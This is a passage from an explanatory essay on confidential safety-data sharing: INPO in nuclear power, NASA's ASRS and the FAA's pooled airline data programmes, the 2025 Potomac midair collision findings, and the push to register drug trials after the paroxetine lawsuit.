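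This is a strong argument for keeping interviews and field notes private, but a weaker one for hiding a single number. A published rating would not reveal who had said what, but it might lead utilities to fight over it, especially if lawyers or state regulators could use it against them. Secrecy also hid less at Peach Bottom than it might seem, because the NRC had reached similar conclusions from its own inspections. INPO's secrecy is harder to defend in the case of the other utilities that owned shares in the plant. They were INPO members and had money at stake, but Pate still had to ask Philadelphia Electric to send them his letter.

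Secrecy also makes it harder to tell how well INPO's ratings work. If the ratings were public, researchers could compare plants that narrowly received a 4 with plants that narrowly received a 3, and see whether the worse grade led to faster improvement. Because they are secret, outsiders have to judge INPO mainly by the industry's overall record.

### What the safety record can prove

That record is impressive. Emergency shutdowns became rare, as the previous section described. The typical plant's capacity factor, its output as a share of what it could generate at full power all year, was 63% in the early 1980s. The median was above 91% in 2007 and above 93% at the end of 2024. By 2007, radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. However, emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

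Capacity factors are an imperfect measure of safety. Plants that refuel every 18 months instead of every 12 spend less time shut down, whether or not they are safer. A plant can also generate plenty of electricity while a hidden fault gets worse, as happened with the acid damage at Davis-Besse.

Emergency shutdowns are a better measure because they put heavy stress on equipment and start most unplanned outages. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) used a statistical model of the time between unplanned outages and found that the risk of one fell after Three Mile Island. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate INPO's effect from that of the other changes the accident brought.

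Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some companies began running large fleets of reactors. Deregulation and consolidation were associated with a roughly 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors had fewer and shorter outages.

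Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same period. In an invented example, emergency shutdowns fall from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the others. These are drops of 0.5 and 0.3, so the method attributes the difference of 0.2 to the sale. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

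Hausman found that safety improved on several measures after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. Her explanation, in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), is that managers in a competitive market have a strong interest in avoiding safety incidents. An incident can close the reactor, which stops it from generating power to sell.

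Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, questioned the size of the improvement. They found errors in the methods and data of research that used emergency shutdowns to measure the effect of deregulation. Correcting these errors made the effect of the sales much smaller and less statistically significant. Hausman had also called for much more research, noting that the reactors were ageing and some might struggle to make a profit. An owner with little profit to protect has less reason to avoid a shutdown.

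Hausman's comparison does not measure INPO's own contribution, because INPO evaluated the sold reactors and the others alike, and any benefit it brought to both groups cancels out. Her study is still relevant to whether competition undermines safety. Reactors that moved into competitive markets remained INPO members, and neither her results nor Lei and Tsai's corrections suggest that the sales made them less safe.

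## Confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers

Nuclear utilities report what happens at their plants. In American aviation, people who make or witness mistakes can also report them directly, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system was set up after a 1974 crash that repeated another airline's near miss almost exactly.

### A warning that stayed inside United

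In October 1974 a United Airlines flight was descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when a controller cleared it to approach runway 12. The captain saw an altitude of 1,800 feet on the side view of his chart and thought the clearance let him descend straight to it. But 1,800 feet was safe only after a point called Round Hill. Before that the minimum was 3,400 feet, because the ground rose to almost 1,800 feet. The crew landed safely and discovered the mistake when they looked at the chart again.

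In January that year United had started a programme that let its pilots report incidents anonymously and promised not to punish them. The crew reported their mistake, and United investigated. Its representative contacted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the Dulles control tower and came away believing that controllers would issue this clearance closer to the airport in future, and would watch flights on radar when they had time. United also showed the chart to several other pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore made no recommendation to the FAA and sent its own crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

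Six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, high winds at Washington's National airport forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared it for the same approach when it was 44 miles away. The captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum during the descent but decided it did not apply. The plane sank slightly below 1,800 feet in turbulence and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

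The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, found that the pilots and the controller had each relied on the other. The pilots thought a controller would not clear them for the approach until they were past all obstacles, while the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on the chart. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) called it "most unfortunate" that other airlines had not received United's warning. The report does not name United, but NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) does.

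United wanted to know whether its own pilots were likely to repeat the mistake. Once it had warned them, it had little reason to think about TWA's pilots, and it does not seem to have been hiding anything.

Better sharing between airlines might not have prevented the crash, because the FAA already knew about the ambiguity. The US Air Force and TWA had both told it that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. The FAA failed to act on this for several years, which the NTSB listed among the factors that contributed to the crash. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the regulator had a warning and did too little with it. United's report would have added evidence that the wording had already brought a crew close to disaster at a particular airport.

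### Why the FAA handed the system to NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. Their fear was reasonable, since the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences.

In spring 1975 the FAA tried to remove this fear by running a reporting programme itself. The agency promised to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) made exceptions for accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA, on a form with spaces for a name and a signature. Reporters who wanted anonymity had to request it in writing, and the agency offered it only as far as the law allowed.

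Pilots were therefore reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could ground them. William Reynard, a lawyer who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, recalled that the aviation community soon had misgivings. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he explains that the FAA then asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA had no power to punish anyone in aviation, and its researchers wanted first-hand accounts of human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

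The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, and NASA runs it. Like INPO, NASA is a trusted intermediary, but the airlines do not own it. Representatives of airlines, unions and other aviation groups advise NASA through a committee that has helped to shape the system from the start. NASA does not decide whether pilots keep their licences, so they risk less by being frank with it.

### What happens to a report

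Anyone can file a report, on paper or online, and most come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. A pilot who has descended too early, as the United captain did, describes the event in her own words and fills in details such as the weather and the type of aircraft. An identification strip at the top of the form has her name, address and telephone numbers.

NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and sends both to the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. The form carries a warning not to use it for either.

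Two specialists then read the report within three days, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021). Hooey, then the director of ASRS, said its analysts were qualified pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics with more than 30 years' experience each. They look for urgent hazards and match reports of the same event so they can compare, for example, the pilot's account with the controller's. They also select some reports for full analysis and code these by type of event and contributing causes.

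If something is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter. The analyst may ask the pilot why she thought the lower altitude applied, which a form might not bring out. But analysts may not contact anyone else to check the account. Doing so could reveal who reported it, and ASRS lacks the resources to investigate each case.

Next, NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy, so the reporter has the only proof of filing. The analysts delete the names of people and companies from the rest of the report, along with aircraft registration numbers, and make details such as the date less precise. In 1996 NASA said that it had handled more than 338,000 reports without violating any reporter's confidentiality, and in 2021 the FAA said there had still been no breach.

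Many of the reports, with names removed, then go into a database that anyone can search online. If a report points to an urgent hazard, ASRS also sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. A monthly newsletter, *Callback*, reprints instructive reports for pilots and controllers. If the system had existed in October 1974, it could have warned the FAA's headquarters about the Dulles approach and told TWA's pilots about it without mentioning United.

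### The terms of immunity

The reporter has two kinds of legal protection. One limits how the FAA can use the report. Federal regulations (14 CFR 91.25) bar the agency from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA who filed a report.

The FAA can still find out about a violation in another way, for instance from a controller who saw the plane on radar. The pilot then needs the other protection, which is limited immunity from penalties. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

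- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
- No FAA enforcement action has found that she committed another violation in the five years before the event.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

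The returned strip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. The FAA can still record that she broke the rules, and that finding prevents her from using the immunity again for five years. She can file as many reports as she likes during that time, because only the finding counts against her. Controllers have separate terms under their own programme.

These terms are stricter than those of 1975, which protected everyone involved. The FAA narrowed the immunity in July 1979 after a period of controversy. Reynard thought the broader version would eventually have led to the loss of both the immunity and ASRS itself, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He considered the ban on using reports essential, but thought a reporting system might conceivably start without immunity from penalties.

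### Reports from individuals, not firms

ASRS avoids the problem in the earlier ten-firm example, where each company had to decide whether to disclose its own failures. With ASRS, the pilot decides whether to report, and her employer cannot stop her. Her report may help TWA, United and every other airline without any airline having to choose to help its rivals.

A pilot's incentives also differ from a company's. A pilot who has made a mistake may save her licence by filing a report, whether or not anyone else files one, so ASRS can let every airline read its database without worrying about free riders. Pilots who have broken no rule need other reasons to report, such as concern for safety and some sign that NASA uses what they send. Partly for this reason, ASRS acknowledges each report and publishes what it learns.

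Airlines also run their own reporting programmes, and many pass copies of the reports to ASRS. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, written around 2002, warns that an airline may be tempted to suppress information that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. The United case shows that a warning can fail to reach other airlines even without that motive.

A typical report also gives competitors little advantage. Airlines fly similar planes to the same airports and talk to the same controllers, so a confusing chart is a hazard to all of them. An account of how a crew misread it contains safety information but almost nothing about the airline's technical progress.

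Because ASRS removes company names, however, readers of the database cannot tell whether several accounts of poorly trained crews come from the same airline. The system is therefore better at finding hazards that airlines share than at identifying a bad airline.

### What reports have changed

NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight, such as takeoff and landing. ASRS researchers used pilots' reports to study distraction in the cockpit. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS also helped to change the second pilot's title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". The new title makes it clearer that this pilot's job is to watch the flight and catch mistakes.

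These accounts come from the agency that runs the system, and they do not show how much of each change came from reports. The results of individual alerts are easier to count. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, Connell (2017), then the programme's director, counted 887 responses to the 2,100 alerts sent between 2007 and 2016. The recipient had acted because of the alert in 21% of the responses, or about 190, and had started to in another 12%. Recipients disputed the facts in 21%, which is unsurprising because analysts can check a report only with its author.

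ASRS does not follow up to make sure anyone acts. In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, Connell explains that it stays out of decisions about remedies because even a slight appearance of bias could discourage reports. INPO's teams, in contrast, return to a plant to see what it has done about their recommendations, a form of influence that NASA has given up to keep reporters' trust.

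No one can count the crashes that ASRS has prevented, either. Crashes in which a crew in full control flies into the ground, as at Dulles, have fallen sharply, but much of the decline is due to equipment. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* calls this requirement the most significant action to result from the accident. It says the device and its successor helped cut the rate of such crashes from one in every 3 million flights to less than one in every 20 million.

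### What the numbers cannot show

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports since it opened and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received only 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of that month's reports and controllers only 3%, perhaps because controllers have their own programme. ASRS issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. In its first quarter, in 1976, it issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, or about one for every 11, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The rate may have fallen because analysts now see more reports of hazards they already know about, or because they have less time for each report.

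These figures do not measure how safe flying is. Calculating a rate requires the number of times something happened and the number of flights on which it could have happened, and voluntary reports give neither. Reports doubled from 45,603 in 2007 to 91,970 in 2016, but this may be because more people had heard of the system or found it easier to use.

The number of reports can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose pilots at one airport make 100 runway mistakes in a year and report 80 of them, while pilots at another make 400 and report 60. The first airport has more reports but a quarter as many mistakes. If the second airport then encourages its pilots to report more, it will look less safe even though they make no more mistakes than before.

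The people who report are not a random sample either. A pilot who has broken a rule and wants immunity has a strong reason to file, and may describe the event in a way that reduces the blame. Someone who saw a hazard but did nothing wrong has less reason to file. Even honest reporters make errors: according to the FAA's guide to the database, senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. The guide advises against using the reports to establish trends, but recommends them for identifying hazards that deserve further study.

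A single report can be enough to reveal a hazard. One account of the Dulles near miss would have shown the FAA that its wording could send a plane towards a mountain, even if nobody knew how many other crews had made the same mistake. To find out how often crews made it, investigators would have needed records of every flight, and most of those belonged to the airlines.

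## Airlines that pool their safety data

Airlines learn about hazards from employee reports, which a committee can investigate, and from the data their planes record in flight. Since 2007 a growing number of US airlines have put both into a shared pool, which also includes the government's radar data.

### A committee that can act on reports

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) invites employees of airlines and repair stations to report mistakes and hazards voluntarily. The FAA established it in 1997, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. The FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees* states that ASAP still covered only the pilots of one airline when Sandia Laboratories studied how the programme's committee made decisions, in a report published in 2000.

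Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, descends too early and reports the mistake to her airline. An event review committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually her union decides whether to accept the report. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on a crash near Washington in January 2025, lists the conditions for acceptance. The pilot's report must be timely and detailed, and any violation must be inadvertent and not grossly negligent. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) gives it some discretion over late reports. An accepted report cannot be the basis for disciplinary action.

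The committee then looks for a remedy, such as more training for the pilot or a clearer procedure for the whole airline. NASA takes no part in such decisions, so ASAP is closer to United's 1974 programme. Unlike that programme, ASAP normally gives the FAA a seat on the committee, so a warning like the one about Dulles would reach the agency directly.

But ASAP depends on an agreement that managers and unions both want to keep. Between 2006 and 2008, programmes at several airlines lapsed in disputes over discipline. By contrast, federal regulations protect a pilot who files with NASA, whatever her employer thinks of her. When an ASAP agreement ends, other airlines also lose the reports.

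### What the flight recorders add

A pilot may not notice a mistake, or may decide not to report it. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) can find such mistakes in the data that planes record automatically. An airline's software can check each flight against set limits and flag, for example, an approach that was too fast or too steep. One fast approach may mean little, but if crews from the whole airline keep arriving too fast at the same runway, the approach procedure itself may be badly designed.

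Flight recorders show what a plane did but not why. Their data can show how often crews descend below a safe altitude, but the airline needs a crew's own report to learn whether they misread the chart or misheard the controller.

Pilots had good reason to be wary of a system that monitored them whether or not they reported anything. The FAA, airlines and unions spent about ten years developing legal protections, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), describes airlines and pilots sharing combined data, without names, so that the FAA can follow national trends.

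### Who holds the data and who sees them

The FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in October 2007, and seven airlines signed up. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. The airline members account for more than 99% of US air carrier operations, according to NBAA, a business aviation association.

The FAA chose the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, as the trusted intermediary to hold and analyse the airlines' data. In the early design, the data sat on separate private servers and analysts ran queries across all of them. MITRE removes identifying details, combines the airlines' data and adds public sources such as weather and airport records. By the time of the 2025 crash, ASIAS had access to hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, as well as radar data from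 more than 120 million flights and recorder data from more than 32 million flights.

In 2015 the members agreed to let analysts match different records of the same flight. An odd movement in the recorder data is easier to interpret alongside the crew's report and the radar track. ASIAS says the change made possible a 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide planes to a runway.

Since 2010 ASIAS has given its members benchmarks that let each airline compare its own figures with a combined norm for the industry, but not with those of a named rival. If an airline had 40 badly controlled approaches per 10,000 flights and the norm were 25, its managers would know that they had a problem, but not which competitor did best. ASIAS therefore lacks the peer pressure that INPO's ratings create, but its members take less of a risk by sharing their data.

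Removing names may not be enough to keep an airline's data private. Suppose only two airlines fly to an airport, with 10,000 flights each, and the combined rate of some error is 30 per 10,000 flights. An airline whose own rate is 20 can work out that its rival's is 40. So the pool also needs rules about which questions analysts may answer. Participants can ask for combined analyses, but ASIAS does not evaluate individual events.

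Only contributors may use the airlines' confidential data, which discourages free riding. In the earlier formula, *x* would be 1 for benchmarks and dashboards, because an airline that stays out loses them, and closer to 0 for the lessons that the FAA publishes to everyone. The FAA has used ASIAS data to issue alerts about takeoffs with the wing flaps in the wrong position and about pilots at San Francisco using performance figures for the wrong runway.

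Even the NTSB, which investigates accidents, has limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, it may request information only about specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS executive board must approve each request and whatever the NTSB makes public from the information it receives.

### From a finding to an agreed measure

ASIAS analyzes hazards, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a separate body of government and industry representatives, decides what airlines should do about them. CAST grew out of two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet flight in May and TWA Flight 800 in July, which together killed 340 people. In February 1997, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The FAA and the industry chartered CAST later that year.

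CAST calls its measures safety enhancements. It looks for measures that are effective and affordable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and airlines commit to carrying them out. The FAA describes their participation as voluntary.

ASIAS analysts finished the pool's first study in 2008. It examined alarms from the modern version of the ground-warning device that the FAA required after the Dulles crash. A pilot who hears an alarm and climbs away safely has not had an accident, but hundreds of alarms in the same place suggest a problem with the route or the equipment. In 2009 CAST adopted the first of three safety enhancements based on this work.

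Five years later CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on pooled data, without an accident or incident as the trigger. The FAA also started to act on collision risk. At Denver, planes approaching two parallel runways were setting off one another's collision alarms. ASIAS analysts helped a team from the FAA and industry study the problem, and in 2022 the airport adopted an approach to one of the runways that is angled by 3 degrees to keep the planes further apart. ASIAS calls this the end of a decade-long effort, so even a successful use of the data can take years.

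Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* counted 19 safety enhancements based on the programme's data when it was written. The count shows that airlines and regulators use the pooled data, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the enhancements prevented.

### The 83% figure

CAST is best known for a large fall in the risk of dying on a US airliner. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. According to ASIAS, CAST reported the same percentage fall in a different measure, the fatal accident rate, in the fall of 2007. The original federal goal used a version of that rate, fatal accidents per million flight hours, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

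The fatal accident rate and fatality risk can move differently. Suppose one crash kills all 100 people on a plane and another accident kills one person out of 100. The fatal accident rate counts both equally. For fatality risk, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) adds up the proportion of people killed in each accident, so the first counts as 1 and the second as 0.01. CAST calls the total "full planeload equivalents". Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives a total of 13.9 from 65 accidents, some of which destroyed a plane without killing everyone aboard. Dividing such a total by the number of flights gives a rate. The statistician Arnold Barnett wrote in *Measure for Measure* (2007) that experts had not agreed on the best way to measure the risk of flying.

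Because crashes with no survivors are so rare, the percentage fall in risk depends heavily on the years chosen. If a hypothetical starting period had six planeload equivalents and a later one had one, over the same number of flights, the risk would have fallen by 83%. One more crash with no survivors in the later period would reduce the fall to 67%. At the actual rate from 2000 to 2022, one such crash equals about 20 months of risk.

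The fall is probably real, given how large it is, but pooled data cannot have caused much of it. ASIAS began only in October 2007, and CAST did not adopt a measure based on ASIAS data until 2009. Before that, CAST could draw on accident investigations and whatever airlines had learned from their own programmes. The FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities" as well as CAST.

Flying was also getting safer elsewhere. Barnett found that one passenger died for every 1.3 million boardings worldwide between 1988 and 1997, and one for every 2.7 million in the following decade, MIT News reported. His MIT study puts the long-run decline in risk at about 7% a year, or about half every decade. If the US had only kept up with that trend, its risk would have fallen by about 50% instead of 83%. The difference could reflect CAST's work, better equipment, other rules or chance.

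The effect of ASIAS on safety would be hard to isolate because almost every US airline now belongs, which leaves few outsiders to compare with members, as with INPO. Comparing early members with later ones would have been difficult even in its first years. Fatal accidents were already too rare, and a comparison of near misses would have needed confidential data from airlines that had not yet joined.

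CAST set a further goal of halving the fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025, the United States had its deadliest air accident since November 2001.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a path on the FAA's charts that followed the river's east bank and crossed beneath the approach to runway 33.

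The route had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach, and less if it strayed further over the river. Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the limit kept them clear of planes. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and planes apart, and did not say so on its chart.

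The danger was visible in several sets of records, which the NTSB compared after the crash:

| Record | What it showed near the airport | Who could use it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Airline employees' reports (ASAP) | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Each airline for its own reports, ASIAS |
| Planes' recorder data (FOQA) | 5,328 traffic warnings caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | Each airline for its own flights, ASIAS |
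| Reports to NASA (ASRS) | 33 close calls with helicopters, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| FAA radar data, screened for risk | 15,214 encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| FAA radar tracks used mainly to study efficiency | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

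ASIAS analysts counted the 15,214 encounters from radar data after the crash, although the NTSB's chair had described the source in March 2025 as a voluntary reporting system, according to FlightGlobal. In each, a plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which happened on 1.6% of flights. Many were probably routine, because controllers often let pilots who could see another aircraft keep clear of it themselves. The radar data do not show when pilots were doing so. The 85 cases in which the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically are harder to dismiss as routine.

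Some pilots had described the problem clearly. In April 2024 an airline captain reported to NASA that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his plane on approach to the airport and that controllers had not warned him. He suggested better separation between planes and helicopters. Near misses like this were easy to overlook because employees filed 16,116 ASAP reports related to the airport over the same period as the 85 close calls, so only about one in 190 concerned a helicopter coming too close.

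PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, though with a lag of three to six months. It still found no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters. Airliners carry a system that warns of nearby traffic and then, if the threat grows, orders the pilot to climb or descend. The system does not give these orders to a descending plane below 900 feet, where planes landing on runway 33 encountered the helicopters. It still gives the warnings, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not store them in their recorder data. PSA also had no access to the FAA's radar measurements of how close aircraft came to each other.

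Comparing the airport near Washington with others would even have been reassuring. Planes near it received 13.9 alarms ordering them to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and it ranked 114th out of 257 airports. The same kind of alarm had helped analysts find a collision risk at Denver. Near Washington, ASIAS used these alarms to identify some risk around two bridges farther from the runways, but it could not detect the conflict closer in because it can compare only what its members' instruments record.

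The FAA's air traffic organisation, which runs the control towers, had the best data and still missed the danger. One of its computer systems, which scans radar records for encounters that might be risky, flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and the rules allowed controllers to let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. The FAA had not used its other radar records to track helicopters that flew too high. When investigators checked 13 months of those records, they found that 260 of the 523 helicopters on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision occurred had exceeded the route's altitude limit at least once.

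Controllers at the tower had also formed a working group on helicopters after a near miss in May 2013, but the FAA did not adopt its proposals for Route 4, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* by Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on safety data. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because these made the facility "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation after she raised concerns. Her account suggests that an organisation can have a motive to hide its errors even if it has no competitors.

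The Army was not part of the pool, although military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on routes near the airport in the 13 months before the crash. It did not request the FAA's data or routinely use what the FAA published, and it had no programme for checking its helicopters' flight data. An Army official testified that the Pentagon required one but had not funded it. Controllers had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but no military operator, and Army pilots did not know that their helicopters were setting off alarms in airliners.

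In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the crash mainly on placing the route so close to the approach and on several organisations' failure to deal with known risks, AVweb's *NTSB* reported. It also concluded that limited access to the data and limited use of it had made the hazard harder to find. It recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Pilots' reports need confidentiality, but the FAA already owned the radar records that showed the danger most clearly, and it could publish a count of encounters without naming any pilot or airline.

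The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 in March 2025. It then used radar tracks, collision alarms and reports of near collisions to check helicopter routes at other airports, and found hazards there too. That review did not include Washington National. The FAA told the NTSB in January 2026 that it had since analyzed Washington National's routes in depth, but it had not yet given investigators the analysis.

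## Registering drug trials before they begin

Drug companies learn what a new medicine does mostly from clinical trials, which compare patients who take it with patients who take a placebo or another treatment. When a trial fails, the result could help doctors and rivals about to test a similar drug. The company that paid for the trial has less reason to publish the result, because bad news about a drug reduces sales. Before 2005, a company could often keep the public from learning that the trial existed.

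### What the journals left out

Publication bias means that trials with favourable results are more likely to appear in print than trials without them. In 2008 a team led by Erick Turner, a psychiatry researcher in Oregon, measured it for antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, so the FDA's files include trials that no journal printed. Turner's team took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from those files and looked for each one in the journals. A later review, *Reporting bias in medical research*, gives the counts:

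| FDA's judgement | Trials | Unpublished | Published as positive | Published as not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |

Journals published 51 trials of the antidepressants, of which 48 (94%) seemed to favour the drug. The FDA judged that the drugs had succeeded in 38 of 74 trials (51%). *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) put the drugs' average advantage over a placebo at 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat the placebo, but the journals overstated their advantage by about a third.

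Researchers and journals, as well as companies, were responsible for trial results staying hidden. In *Clinical trial registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and other editors of leading medical journals (2004) admitted that both were usually most enthusiastic about trials in which a treatment worked. But the editors thought results were particularly likely to stay hidden when those results threatened someone's financial interests.

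### The suit over paroxetine

On 2 June 2004, New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for fraud. He alleged that the company had run at least five studies of paroxetine in children and adolescents but published only one (CNN/Money, 2004). According to PBS (2004), he accused GSK of suppressing four studies that failed to show the drug worked in young patients and that suggested it might increase suicidal thinking. He also cited a 1998 internal document about the need to "manage the dissemination of data in order to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". GSK replied that the document did not reflect its position and that it had acted responsibly.

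GSK settled with New York in August, paying $2.5m, a small sum for one of the world's largest drug companies. It also promised to post the results of all its trials conducted after 27 December 2000, according to Psychiatric News' *GSK to Post All Study Results On Web Site* (2004). It still called the charges unfounded. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had been working on the new policy for months before Spitzer sued, so the suit may only have sped it up.

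Eli Lilly had already announced a similar plan, but in September Psychiatric News reported no sign that the rest of the industry would follow. Companies were offering to release data from unpublished studies to try to avoid stricter requirements, according to *Clinical Trial Listings and Results Go Public* in Applied Clinical Trials.

### The editors' rule

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if it was listed in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. Eleven journals adopted it together, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*.

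Rennie pointed out in *Trial Registration* that the idea of registering trials was 30 years old, but nobody had built a comprehensive system. A 1997 US law required companies to register trials of new drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Applied Clinical Trials judged that the industry had a "fairly poor record" under this law, and some of the entries companies did file were useless. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that in May 2005, 91% of Merck's entries for drug and vaccine trials did not identify the product, using phrases such as "investigational drug" instead.

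Zarin, who ran the registry, and her colleagues then tracked registrations as the editors' deadline took effect. The number of registered studies rose 73% in under five months, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, with a spike around 13 September. The number of companies registering studies rose from 328 to 575 and included all of the 20 largest by US drug sales. Merck cut its share of unidentified products to less than 1%. By April 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials, according to *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007).

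Much of the rise came from studies that the 1997 law did not cover. Universities, foundations and similar bodies registered more than half of the new trials, while industry registered about a third. The law applied only to trials that companies ran under an FDA application to test a new drug, and commercial studies outside that category rose from 77 to 1,348. Commercial studies inside it also rose, from 2,010 to 3,516. Some of these fell outside the law because they did not concern serious conditions, but companies had probably failed to register others that it covered.

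Zarin said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the public did not understand the importance of registries until the outcry over paroxetine and Vioxx, a Merck painkiller with safety problems that had not been disclosed. Even then, she said, registrations surged only after the editors announced their rule.

### Why companies obeyed the editors

Drug companies need journals because doctors and the experts who write treatment guidelines rely on published trials. A company that cannot publish a successful trial loses much of the commercial value of its investment. The editors' penalty was therefore greater for larger trials, and they could impose it without going to court.

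Journal editors also did not have to search for unregistered trials, as a regulator enforcing a registration law would. Companies that wanted to publish brought their trials to the editors, who only had to check when each one was registered.

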